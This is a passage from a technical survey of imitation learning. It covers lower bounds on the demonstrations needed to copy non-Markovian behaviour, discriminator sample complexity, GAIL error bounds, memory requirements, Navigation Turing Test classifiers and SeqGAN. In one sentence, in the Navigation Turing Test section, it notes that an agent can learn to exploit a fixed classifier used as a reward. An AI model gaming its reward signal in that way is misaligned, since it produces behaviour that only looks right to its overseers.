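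Each path has probability $1/(N+1)$, so a given path is missing from all $N$ recordings with probability $(1-1/(N+1))^N$, which is always at least $1/e$, or about 0.37. Now suppose that a coin flip decided the demonstrator's answer for each path. The recordings then contain no information about the answer on a missing path. If the learner presses left with probability $x$ there, its L1 error on that path is $2(1-x)$ if the demonstrator presses left and $2x$ if the demonstrator presses right. These average to 1 for every $x$. Weighting each path by its probability gives

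$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P_E-P_{\hat\pi}\rVert_1\;\ge\;\sum_{\text{paths}}\frac{1}{N+1}\Big(1-\frac{1}{N+1}\Big)^{N}\;\ge\;\frac1e,$$

where $P_E$ and $P_{\hat\pi}$ are the trajectory distributions of the demonstrator and the learner's policy. This is an average over all possible tables of answers, so at least one table must be that hard for the learner.

The learner therefore has an expected error of at least 0.37 after 1,023 recordings of the coin-flip demonstrator, or after 999,999 recordings of the person with the six-digit numbers. About 37% of the paths are missing from the recordings, and the learner can only guess on those, so it presses the wrong button in about 18% of episodes. Adding twenty coin flips to the sequence raises the 1,023 recordings to about a billion. Smaller errors take more recordings. For larger $N$, the proof uses the spare state to make the informative paths rarer,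 and the bound becomes $(S-1)^{H-1}/(e(N+1))$. With $S=3$ and $H=11$, an expected error of 0.01 can take about 37,700 recordings.

(As printed, the theorem names one demonstrator that defeats every learner. This can't be literally true, because a learner could ignore the recordings and happen to produce that demonstrator's answers. The proof shows that every learner has some demonstrator that defeats it.)

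The bound applies to every learner, with or without a discriminator. The learner in the theorem already knows the environment's transition probabilities, so practising in the environment can't help. A whole-trajectory discriminator doesn't help either, because it learns about the demonstrator from the same recordings. If the number 402,917 isn't in those recordings, the discriminator has no information about which button the demonstrator would press.

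Matching single steps takes far fewer demonstrations. A per-step imitator of the person with the buttons only needs estimates of how often the person presses each one after each final digit. About 2,000 recordings would give each estimate a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. But the imitator would press the wrong button about half the time, because when the answers are arbitrary, the last digit gives almost no information about which button is correct.

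A real person would probably follow a rule, such as pressing left for even numbers, rather than give a million unrelated answers. A learner that tries this rule early needs only a few examples. The theorem shows that no learner can copy every possible demonstrator from a manageable number of recordings. The number needed to copy a particular person depends on how regular their behaviour is and whether the learner's assumptions fit it.

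### Matching total reward instead

Lazzati and Metelli match the distribution of the total reward in an episode, which is less demanding than matching trajectories. This distribution retains some information that average reward loses, such as how much risk the demonstrator takes.

In one example, the demonstrator first receives a random reward of 0 or 1. The environment then moves to the same state in either case, and the demonstrator chooses the other reward, so the total is always 1. A Markov imitator can't tell which reward came first, so its total is 1 only half the time and otherwise 0 or 2. The imitator can match the average of 1, but the earth mover's distance between the two distributions of totals is 0.5 however it chooses the second reward.

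Whether the exponential bound applies depends on the choice of distance. It applies under total variation, because a reward function can give every trajectory a different total reward. Under the earth mover's distance, totals that are close together count as nearly the same, so small differences between trajectories matter little.

The table lists how many demonstrations are sufficient, according to Lazzati and Metelli, for an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Here $A$ is the number of actions, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the confidence level.

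| What the learner knows | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| The reward | $SAH^6/\varepsilon^3$ |
| The reward and the transition probabilities | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The transition probabilities | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |

If the reward and transition probabilities are known, reducing the error to 5% of the largest possible total reward requires a constant times 400 demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. The last row assumes a solver for a hard optimisation problem, and Lazzati and Metelli leave open whether an efficient solver exists.

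On 50 small random problems with non-Markovian demonstrators, the first method's error fell from 0.081 to 0.005 as the number of demonstrations rose from 20 to 10,000. The error of memoryless behavioural cloning fell from 0.099 to 0.068 and levelled off. When the demonstrators were Markov, behavioural cloning did slightly better at every sample size, so the additional memory slightly reduces accuracy when the demonstrator doesn't use any.

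Matching total rewards takes fewer demonstrations because it ignores differences between trajectories with similar totals. If the reward is known and doesn't depend on which button the person presses, an imitator that presses at random matches the distribution of totals perfectly. Matching the totals under every possible reward is a stronger test. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, an exact match would determine the whole trajectory distribution, but an approximate match would not. The random imitator would probably pass an approximate test too, because a sum of per-step rewards can't single out an arbitrary half of the million numbers.

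### What a discriminator can learn from a finite sample

A discriminator that can represent any function will find differences between two samples even when both come from the same distribution. Suppose it receives 1,000 recordings of the person with the buttons and 1,000 episodes from a perfect copy. On average, only about one of the million numbers appears in both samples, so the discriminator can separate them almost perfectly by memorising which numbers belong to which sample.

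Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove a similar result for high-dimensional Gaussian data in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the true distribution and a finite sample from it is always $\log 2$, its maximum. Two finite samples from the same distribution can therefore look completely different, and a generator that has memorised the training data can match that data perfectly while remaining as far as possible from the true distribution.

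Real discriminators can't represent every function, and Arora and colleagues show that this limit makes learning from samples possible. They define the neural net distance between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ as the largest difference in average output that any discriminator in a class $\mathcal F$ can achieve:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\,\big|.$$

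If the discriminators have $p$ parameters, the distance measured on samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the true distance, with probability at least $1-e^{-p}$, once each sample has size

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $L$ limits how fast the output can change with the parameters. The proof works because a class with few parameters contains few substantially different discriminators, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate every discriminator's average output at once. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) shows that comparing sample averages in this way is essentially the best possible estimator, so another estimator can't greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

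By this formula, the sample a recurrent discriminator needs should grow roughly in proportion to the episode's length, whereas Lazzati and Metelli's bound grows exponentially. The network uses the same parameters at every step, so $p$ doesn't grow with the length of the episode. $L$ can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but only its logarithm appears in the formula.

The two results are compatible because a small neural net distance doesn't imply a small total variation distance. Arora and colleagues prove that a discriminator with $p$ parameters can't reliably distinguish a distribution from a fixed collection of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples from it, ignoring logarithmic factors. An imitator that produced only those trajectories would pass, however varied the demonstrator's behaviour. More training data for the discriminator wouldn't change this, because the limit comes from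 the network's size. Forty coin flips have about a trillion possible paths, and no practical network could store an arbitrary answer for each. The discriminator would miss most of the imitator's wrong answers, so a moderate sample would be enough to confirm that it had found no difference, but not that the imitator matched the demonstrator.

### The trade-off in GAIL

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, work out this trade-off for GAIL. Their discriminators score single state-action pairs with outputs between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Given $m$ pairs each from the demonstrator and the imitator, the neural net distance between their true frequencies is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

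$$B=\text{Appr}+2\hat{\mathcal R}_E+2\hat{\mathcal R}_\pi+12\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\hat\epsilon.$$

Appr is the smallest distance that any available policy achieves on the samples, and $\hat\epsilon$ is how far training falls short of it. The terms $\hat{\mathcal R}_E$ and $\hat{\mathcal R}_\pi$ are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the discriminators can fit random labels on the demonstrator's and the imitator's samples. If the discriminators can fit every possible labeling, each complexity equals $\Delta$ and the bound exceeds $4\Delta$, which is useless because the distance can never exceed $2\Delta$.

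A very simple class has the opposite problem. If it contains only constant functions, the distance is always zero, whatever the imitator does. Xu and colleagues account for this in a second bound, on the difference in expected discounted reward:

$$V_{\pi_E}-V_\pi\;\le\;\frac{\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\,B.$$

The coefficient $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}$ is the total weight needed to write the true reward $r$ as a weighted sum of discriminators plus a constant. A richer discriminator class lowers this coefficient but raises the complexities in $B$.

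Xu and colleagues varied this richness with a gradient penalty, the regulariser that WASABI also uses. On three simulated robots, with three runs each, moderate penalties of 0.1 or 1 worked better than no penalty or a penalty of 10. They also expected fewer network layers to help, but found no significant effect.

The bounds extend to histories if the history replaces the state, although Xu and colleagues don't take this step. Suppose, for example, that $r$ equals 1 when a patient gets a second dose on the same day and 0 otherwise. If the current state doesn't record the morning dose, no weighted sum of per-step discriminators equals $r$, so the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no assurance about double doses. A history-conditioned class can make the coefficient finite, but its complexities are likely to be larger.

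The bound is also looser for a whole-trajectory discriminator because it has fewer samples. With 50 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, $\Delta=1$ and 95% confidence, the square-root term in $B$ is about 0.10 for single steps and 3.3 for complete trajectories, which exceeds the largest possible distance of 2. Even the single-step figure is optimistic, because the bound assumes independent samples and neighbouring steps are usually similar. The samples are even less independent when a recurrent discriminator scores every step, because each history contains the whole previous history plus one new step.

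These are worst-case guarantees, and networks often generalise from much less data, so the bound doesn't establish whether 50 demonstrations were too few for GAIL-RR's recurrent discriminator. Given the bound, though, low discriminator accuracy on 50 trajectories is weak evidence that two trajectory distributions match.

### Demonstrators with a small memory

The exponential cost disappears if the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the past only through a small memory that the learner knows how to compute. Suppose the memory $m_t$ takes one of $M$ values and follows a known update,

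$$m_{t+1}=u(m_t,s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The next pair $(s_{t+1},m_{t+1})$ then depends only on the current pair and the action, so the problem is Markov on $S\times M$. The demonstrator also chooses actions based only on the current pair. If the imitator does the same, and neither policy changes over time, a discriminator that scores single triples $(s,m,a)$ is enough to match complete trajectories.

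In the repeated left-or-right choice, the memory needs three values: no choice yet, left and right. Adding it turns the single state into three, and a per-step discriminator on these states can detect every change of direction.

Lazzati and Metelli quote an upper bound of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, on the number of demonstrations needed to match a Markov demonstrator's expected reward. Including the memory in the state replaces $S$ with $SM$, so the bound grows in proportion to $M$. Their own method also adds a memory to the state. This memory is the total reward so far, rounded to a multiple of $\theta$. It takes about $H/\theta$ values, and its update is known because the reward is known.

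A small memory isn't enough to reduce the number of recordings needed if the learner doesn't know how that memory is updated. The demonstrator that gives an arbitrary answer to each sequence of ten coin flips never needs more than 128 memory values. After seven flips, there are only 128 possible pasts. After eight, the demonstrator only has to remember how its answer will depend on the last two flips, which can happen in only 16 ways. The bound of 1,023 recordings still applies because the learner doesn't know which pasts the demonstrator treats alike.

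Partial knowledge of the update can be nearly as good as full knowledge. Suppose the learner knows that the answer depends on just one of the ten flips, but not which one or in which direction. Then only 20 rules are possible, and after 12 recordings the chance that any wrong rule still fits all of them is below 0.5%. A recurrent discriminator relies on a weaker form of partial knowledge, since its architecture and training favour some ways of summarising the past over others. If human habits fit these ways of summarising, a moderate number of recordings may be enough, but the bounds above cannot show that they do.

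### How much memory a demonstrator requires

In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), Li and colleagues define the smallest memory that can reproduce a given demonstrator. The memory is a discrete code with a deterministic update,

$$c_t=F_t(c_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}),$$

and the policy may use only this code and the current observation $o_t$. It has to give every action exactly the probability that the demonstrator gives it after the same history. The required memory at step $t$ is the smallest possible conditional entropy of $c_t$ given $o_t$, which is the average number of bits that the code adds to the current observation.

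Two histories can share a code only if the demonstrator behaves the same way after both, now and after every future that could follow both. When this relation sorts histories into consistent groups, those groups are the smallest sufficient memory. But history A can be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C conflict, and the smallest memory is then harder to compute. The definition assumes that the history determines the demonstrator's action probabilities, so it excludes demonstrators with private information.

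In the main example, a robot receives two independent binary cues, one for the side on which to grasp an object and one for the slot in which to place it. The robot then waits. It doesn't need either cue while waiting, but it has to remember both for later, so the required memory is 2 bits. This falls to 1 bit after the grasp and to 0 after the placement. If the slot cue appeared again just before the placement, the robot wouldn't have to remember it in the meantime.

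The required memory depends on the demonstrator's behaviour, not on how complicated the world is. In another task, an object has one of up to 512 hidden masses, but the mass never affects the demonstrator's choices, so the grasp requires no memory. The trained policies stored at most 0.10 bits during it. In a third task, the demonstrator's choices depend only on which quarter of the range a hidden value falls in. The required memory stayed at 2 bits as the number of possible hidden values rose from 32 to 512, and successful policies stored close to 2 bits.

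### Learning what to remember

A network may not learn to meet a requirement even when it is small. Li and colleagues tested this on a standard memory task, which shows a context of one to three bits, hides it during a delay, and then requires the policy to report one of the bits. The policies had 512 recordings and a memory of 16 possible codes. A run passed if the code retained more than 90% of the required information throughout and the policy answered correctly at least 99% of the time.

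The table shows how many of eight runs passed. The first number is for plain imitation, and the second is for imitation with an additional loss for predicting a randomly chosen future action.

| Bits in the context | Delay 10 | Delay 30 | Delay 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 / 8 | 4 / 8 | 0 / 2 |
| 2 | 7 / 7 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 6 / 8 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

None of the 32 runs with two or three bits and a delay of 100 passed. A shortage of demonstrations can't explain this, because even three bits give only 24 combinations of context and question, so 512 recordings cover each about 21 times. A longer delay doesn't require more memory either. The difficulty must lie in training the network to store information that it won't use until much later.

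Runs succeed more often when the memory has more codes than the task requires. On a task that requires exactly eight codes, 0 of 24 runs succeeded with eight codes, 15 of 24 with 16 codes, and 23 of 24 with 24 codes. Larger continuous memories can also work over longer delays. In a maze where the policy has to remember one bit for 100 steps, an ordinary recurrent network with 128 memory units succeeded in seven of eight runs, while the 16-code memory never did. The failures in the table involve compact memories, so they don't show that recurrent networks in general fail at a delay of 100 steps.

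A policy's memory can also work on recordings but fail when the policy acts for itself. In another experiment, the robot had to lift an object to judge its weight and later grasp it from the side that matched that weight. Some policies stored the weight correctly on recorded episodes but chose the correct side only 30% of the time in their own. When a scripted controller did the weighing, they chose correctly 99% of the time. The policies had lifted the object too imprecisely to produce the readings they had learned to interpret. An adversarial method trains on the imitator's own episodes, so it might correct such errors.

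Li and colleagues trained all these policies without a discriminator, so any conclusion about discriminators is an inference. A recurrent discriminator has a similar task, since it must retain an early cue until the demonstrator uses it. Detection can be easier than imitation in one respect, because a discriminator that retains only one of three bits can still catch some wrong answers. But the discriminator also has to learn from an imitator that keeps changing.

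The additional prediction loss might also help a discriminator, though Li and colleagues don't test this. BMIL already uses a similar loss for its shared memory, but it extends at most five steps ahead, whereas Li and colleagues choose a future action from anywhere in the rest of the episode.

If neither the discriminator nor the imitator learns the cue, the discriminator's output can settle at 1/2 and training will look complete. Replacing the last action in some held-out demonstrations with the wrong one can test for this. If the discriminator scores the altered demonstrations as highly as the originals, it can't detect that error, either because it has lost the cue or because it never learned what the cue means.

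## Can classifiers tell human from agent trajectories? The Navigation Turing Test

When a discriminator trains alongside a policy, its training data changes as the policy learns, so a poor result could come from the discriminator, the policy or the interaction between them. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) instead trained classifiers on fixed recordings of people and artificial agents moving through the same video game, and compared the classifiers with human judges.

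### The game and the judges

The player starts on an island and has to reach one of 16 possible goals on a map of about 500 by 320 metres. Seven people supplied 140 recordings. Two agents learned the task by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The symbolic agent receives the direction and distance of the goal, its own position and the average depth of the scene in front of it. The hybrid agent also receives a coarse depth image. Both agents choose among eight actions (do nothing, go forward, or turn left or right by 30, 45 or 90 degrees), whereas the people steered with a keyboard and mouse.

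Sixty judges watched pairs of videos and chose the video in each pair that was more likely to show a human player. Half judged six pairs of a human and the hybrid agent, and the other half judged six pairs of a human and the symbolic agent. Each group also judged four pairs of the hybrid agent and the symbolic agent.

One group of judges picked the human over the hybrid agent 84% of the time, and a second group picked the human over the symbolic agent 77% of the time. The standard deviation between judges was 16 points in both groups. When both videos showed agents, the first group picked the hybrid agent as more human 78% of the time and the second group 62%. The hybrid agent therefore looked more human than the symbolic agent in direct comparisons, yet judges found it slightly easier to tell from a person. Devlin and colleagues suggest that judgements depend on what else the judge has seen.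 Each figure is also based on only four or six pairs of videos, so the choice of videos could explain part of the difference.

### Six classifiers

The classifiers trained on 100 recordings from four of the players and 198 from the agents. The labels gave the true identity of each player, not the judges' opinions. The test used the videos the judges had watched, which came from the other three players and versions of the agents saved at a different point in training.

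In the table, "rank agreement" is the correlation between a classifier's confidence in each human–agent pair and the share of judges who agreed on that pair. The last column shows how often the classifier chose the same agent as most judges. Brackets give the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Classifier | Input | Human–agent pairs correct | Rank agreement | Agent–agent pairs matching judges |
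|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYM-FF | One 3D position | 85.0% (6.2) | 0.36 (0.04) | 47.5% (16.6) |
| SYM-GRU | Five consecutive positions, recurrent | 85.0% (8.2) | 0.17 (0.05) | 40.0% (20.0) |
| VIS-FF | One video frame | 63.3% (4.1) | −0.04 (0.16) | 22.5% (5.0) |
| VIS-GRU | Twenty consecutive frames, recurrent | 76.7% (9.7) | 0.22 (0.27) | 42.5% (12.7) |
| TD-CNN | One image of the whole path from above | 58.3% (7.5) | 0.22 (0.06) | 52.5% (9.4) |
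| BC-CNN | One "bar-code" image, with each video frame squeezed into a line | 71.7% (14.5) | −0.01 (0.13) | 47.5% (5.0) |

The first four classifiers label each position, frame or short sequence separately, and the video with the larger share of "human" labels counts as the human one. The two recurrent classifiers carry no memory from one sequence to the next, so they are effectively windowed discriminators. The last two classify each trajectory as a whole and have no recurrent memory.

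The figures in brackets understate the uncertainty, because all five runs used the same 12 human–agent pairs. An accuracy of 85% means 51 correct choices out of 60, or about ten of the 12 pairs per run. The 95% confidence interval for ten correct out of 12 is 52% to 98%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 2% of the time, so the symbolic classifiers are probably better than chance, but the ranking of the six classifiers is much less certain.

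The symbolic classifiers made 51 correct choices both with and without memory. With video, the recurrent classifier made 46 and the memoryless one 38, a gap of less than two pairs per run. Devlin and colleagues also tried sequences of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and chose the shortest for the symbolic recurrent classifier based on validation results. Neither whole-trajectory classifier was as accurate as the symbolic ones, but they had only 298 training examples, while SYM-FF could train on every position in every recording.

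SYM-FF's result is the most revealing because the classifier receives only single positions, without speed, turns or the order of events. It can only have learned where on the map people and agents spend their time. Perhaps people keep to the paths and agents take shortcuts. The best accuracy in the study therefore required only a difference in visit frequencies, which an ordinary per-step discriminator can already detect.

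### Why the finer judgements were harder

In each of the 12 human–agent pairs, most judges identified the human. A classifier's agreement with the majority on these pairs therefore equals its accuracy at identifying the human, and provides no separate evidence that it judges as people do.

The other two measures do test this, and the classifiers did badly on both. The highest rank agreement was 0.36, below the about 0.59 needed for a correlation over 12 pairs to be statistically significant at the 5% level. On the eight agent–agent pairs, no classifier did noticeably better than guessing.

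A likely explanation is that both agents carry the label "agent", so nothing in training ranks one above the other. Once a classifier has found one cue that reliably separates people from agents, learning others reduces the loss very little. If that cue is that people keep to the paths, the classifier will rank the agents by how far they stray, while the judges may be watching how smoothly the agents turn.

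For checking an imitator, whether a human or an agent produced the trajectory is arguably a better classification target than judges' ratings, since judges can overlook real differences. This may not hold for training, where the policy has to learn which of two flawed behaviours is closer to the demonstrator's. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers directly as rewards, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

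### A statistical test on segments of movement

In *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, Colbert and Saeedi (2022) compare players without training a classifier. They draw segments of $T$ steps from each recording and subtract each segment's first position, so every segment starts at the origin. This removes absolute location, the only information SYM-FF had.

They then measure how far apart two sets of segments are by the maximum mean discrepancy:

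$$\mathrm{MMD}(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are segments from one player, $y$ and $y'$ are segments from the other, and $k$ is a similarity that falls as two segments grow further apart. The discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The test repeatedly draws one small sample from each player and records the discrepancy between the two samples. It then does the same with both samples drawn from the pooled data. The result is the share of pooled discrepancies that exceed a chosen quantile $\alpha$ of the between-player discrepancies. Colbert and Saeedi call this share a p-value. Unlike an ordinary p-value, it settles near $1-\alpha$ when the players are identical (about 90% for $\alpha=0.1$), so it is better read as a similarity score.

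On Devlin and colleagues' recordings, the scores were as follows:

| $T$ | Human and human | Hybrid agent and human | Symbolic agent and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.5% | 19.6% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 89.7% | 19.7% | 8.5% |
| 16 | 90.4% | 20.6% | 8.7% |
| 32 | 88.9% | 20.9% | 7.8% |

The test ranks the hybrid agent as more human, as the judges did in direct comparisons. Segment length made almost no difference. Colbert and Saeedi suggest that either navigation isn't sensitive to it or much longer segments are needed. The second possibility remains open, because the longest human recording has about 1,900 steps, and 32 steps cover less than 2% of it.

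The choice of similarity measure may also make the results vary less with segment length. The measure depends on the total distance between two segments, which overall speed and direction probably dominate. Subtracting the starting point preserves compass direction, so if agents head in different directions than people do, the difference appears at every length.

The human baseline is also generous, because it compares random halves of the same pooled recordings, probably with the same people in both halves. Colbert and Saeedi compared two individuals in their own maze game. At $T=4$, the two people scored 70% against each other, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning scored 74% against both people combined. A low score can therefore come from a different person as well as from an agent. An agent that followed a precomputed navigation map scored 0% at every length.

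*Path Generation and Evaluation in Video Games* (Campa, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same recordings to evaluate a statistical generator of human paths. The test measures whether the generated paths are closer than the agents' paths to real human paths. With one setting of the generator they were closer, which is unsurprising because the generator starts from real human paths. With a noisier setting they were further away. The segments are again short, about 40 steps for a recording of 1,600 steps, because their length grows with the square root of the recording's length.

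### A longer history in a tactical game

*The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) gives its classifier a much longer input, the last 250 states of a turn-based combat game. One branch processes maps of the battlefield, and the other running statistics such as damage dealt and grenades used. The data contain 93,195 games, of which fewer than 4% involve a human.

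Świechowski and Ślęzak report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of "human" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of humans correctly identified). The full model scored 0.92, the recurrent branch alone 0.88, and the map branch alone 0.59. The first two values appear to be averages over humans and bots, while the third matches the score for humans alone. The reported precision and recall for humans alone give F1 scores of 0.84, 0.77 and 0.59.

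The branches differ in the information they receive as well as in memory, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of memory alone. An earlier model without memory scored 0.58, but it trained on 800 games instead of more than 70,000. The network can also infer a game's length from the turn number in its input and from the zeros that pad games with fewer than 250 states. If games with humans tend to be shorter or longer, that alone could raise accuracy.

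### Accurate for the wrong reason

Devlin and colleagues' recordings contain several similar shortcuts. The agents turn by fixed angles, which may leave sharp corners that are visible in just five positions. The bar-code image grows with the number of frames, so it may reveal an episode's length. People also had to end each recording by hand and stood still while doing so. This pause would have identified them, so Devlin and colleagues cut the last one to three seconds of the human videos.

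Imitation training provides direct evidence that discriminators use such clues. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to lift a red block from camera images, using 100 human demonstrations. Their version of GAIL, whose discriminator received single frames, learned the task. When they added two irrelevant blocks, GAIL did much worse. The discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration whatever the arm was doing.

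Two checks support this explanation. When Żołna and colleagues started the imitator's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, the clue disappeared and GAIL did much better. They also collected 25 new demonstrations that they didn't use for training. The discriminator's scores for the training demonstrations approached 1, but it scored the new ones below 0.5, classifying real human behaviour as the imitator's.

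The remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, when little has happened yet. If the discriminator distinguishes the demonstrator's early frames from the imitator's better than chance, TRAIL reverses its loss on those frames, which trains it to stop distinguishing them. With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200 points and GAIL about 30, even though both methods distorted images to reduce overfitting and stopped episodes early to limit false negatives.

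*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* addresses the same weakness. According to this 2023 paper, spurious features can lead the imitator to states that don't correspond to meaningful behaviour.

A discriminator with memory could exploit the blocks even more thoroughly by recognising the starting layout in the first frame and remembering the answer until the end of the episode. Removing its memory would then lower its accuracy on later frames, which would look like evidence of long-range detection even though the discriminator had never compared two distant actions. So even a clear win for a recurrent classifier over a memoryless one, which Devlin and colleagues did not find, would not establish that the recurrent classifier detects long-range patterns.

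TRAIL's remedy should in principle be compatible with long-range detection. In the delayed-cue example, the opening cue is equally common in human and agent episodes, so a discriminator can ignore the cue on its own and still learn which final action should follow it. However, TRAIL would also suppress a real human habit that shows in the opening frames.

### A test that isolates long-range detection

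A conclusive test needs imitators that match the demonstrator in every short window and differ only over longer spans. For example, each episode could consist of 60 left-or-right decisions. The imitator makes each decision by flipping a fair coin. The demonstrator does the same, except that decisions $k+1$ to $k+10$ each repeat the decision made $k$ steps earlier with probability 0.75.

Any $k$ consecutive decisions are then independent coin flips for both parties. The first evidence appears in a window of $k+1$ decisions, which can hold one linked pair. Changing $k$ changes the span but not the number of linked pairs, the episode's length or the frequency of either action. The best possible accuracy on a single input, with equal numbers from each party and the window placed where it holds the most pairs, is as follows:

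| $k$ | Five decisions | Twenty decisions | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 19 | 50% | 62.5% | 80% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The right-hand column stays constant because the whole episode always contains ten linked pairs. If a recurrent classifier's accuracy on new episodes falls from 80% towards 50% as $k$ grows, the drop must come from its memory or training, not from weaker evidence. If its accuracy stays well above that of a windowed baseline at $k=50$, the classifier has connected distant decisions. The imitator is fixed, so instability from training two networks against each other can't affect the result.

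The windowed baseline should classify one window per episode, because adding up outputs from many windows, as Devlin and colleagues' classifiers do, reintroduces long-range information. In the repeated left-or-right choice, for example, a count of left turns is enough to identify the demonstrator.

An experimenter cannot vary the rule behind human recordings, because it is unknown, but can break their long-range links by splicing. The experimenter finds two recordings that match for $w-1$ steps at the same point in the episode and swaps everything after the match. Together, the two new recordings contain the same windows of $w$ steps as the originals, but each joins the beginning of one episode to the end of the other. A classifier can detect the swap only by using more than $w$ steps, and requiring a longer match raises that minimum.

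Real movements rarely coincide exactly, so most splices would leave a small jump that a classifier could detect. Both classes should therefore contain splices, with one class made by joining two episodes by the same person and the other by joining episodes by different people heading for the same goal. If the jumps are similar in size in both classes, the remaining difference is whether the person's habits continue across the join. The test should also use people who don't appear in the training data, and far more of them than Devlin and colleagues had. With 400 independent test episodes, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 14 points for 12 pairs.

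The closest published experiment seems to be in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents on four simulated hand tasks, such as opening a door. A network compresses $H$-step segments of human action into a small set of codes, and the agent learns through reinforcement learning which code to use next. Behaviour within a segment should therefore resemble a person's, while reward determines how the segments follow one another.

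In one experiment, Guo and colleagues varied $H$ from 1 to 9 steps. They used dynamic time warping to measure similarity to human recordings, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and another human recording scores 1. Similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.56, with standard deviations of about 0.2, and task success rose from 25% to 52%. They kept a tenth of the 25 recordings per task for testing, so each comparison used two or three human recordings.

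Nineteen judges also watched videos of the agents paired with human demonstrations. They mistook the best segment-based agent for the human in 39% of pairs, compared with 24% for the same learning algorithm without segments. Perfect imitation would give 50%, so the judges could still often tell the difference.

This experiment varies the span over which an agent copies people, but it doesn't isolate long-range detection, because agents with shorter segments also complete the tasks less often and may differ from people within short windows. Guo and colleagues didn't train a classifier to tell the agents from people, but their agents would suit such a test. If accuracy rose sharply once the classifier's window became longer than $H$, the extra evidence would probably lie in how the agent joins its segments.

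## Whole-response discriminators for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the history is the prompt plus the text so far, and a finished response is a complete trajectory. The imitator's policy already depends on the whole history, so the open choices are how much of the text the discriminator receives and when the imitator gets its reward. Behavioural cloning, usually called supervised fine-tuning in this field, is the baseline that an adversarial method has to beat.

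### SeqGAN and sampled completions

In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a discriminator on complete sequences, observing that most classifiers work well only on finished sequences. This is also a reason to give reward at the end of an episode in BabyAI. Their imitator was an LSTM and their discriminator was a convolutional network. The network scans windows of text with filters and keeps only each filter's strongest response in the sequence. In tests on synthetic data, the widest filters covered the whole sequence. Narrower filters could detect that a phrase occurred, but not where.

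A single verdict at the end doesn't show which token was responsible for it. SeqGAN estimates this by sampling. After the imitator writes token $y_t$, it completes the sequence $N$ times, and the discriminator's average verdict on the completions becomes the value of that token:

$$Q(y_{1:t-1},\,y_t)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}D\big(y^{(n)}_{1:T}\big),\qquad t<T.$$

The last token needs no completions, so its value is the discriminator's score for the full sequence. A policy-gradient update then makes tokens with high values more likely. If completions score 0.8 on average before a token is added and 0.1 after, that token probably made the sequence worse.

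The number of extra tokens grows with the square of the sequence length. With $N$ completions per position, a sequence of $T$ tokens requires $N(T-1)$ completions, which contain $NT(T-1)/2$ extra tokens. For $N=10$, that is 1,900 extra tokens for a 20-token sequence and about five million for a 1,000-token one.

Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised LSTM as the demonstrator, with 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens. They measured how improbable the imitator's sequences were under the demonstrator (lower is better). SeqGAN scored 8.74, supervised training 9.04 and random tokens 10.31. This measure does not account for variety, so an imitator that always wrote the demonstrator's most probable sequence would score better than the demonstrator. In another test, 70 experts judged 60 Chinese quatrains. They took 54% of SeqGAN's poems for human work, compared with 42% for supervised training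 and 60% for real poems.

When the imitator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading. Updating the discriminator frequently kept training stable.

Later work was less favourable to adversarial text generators. Caccia and Larochelle (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, objected that many reports of better quality from these generators ignored a loss of variety. Lowering a supervised model's temperature makes the same trade, because it makes probable tokens even more probable. Over the whole range of temperatures, supervised models offered a better balance of quality and variety than the adversarial ones, and they were easier to train and took less computation. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) attributes the difficulty of adversarial training to noisy gradient estimates combined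 with mode collapse and instability, and notes that these problems led earlier work to start from a supervised model.

### Adversarial distillation from a stronger model

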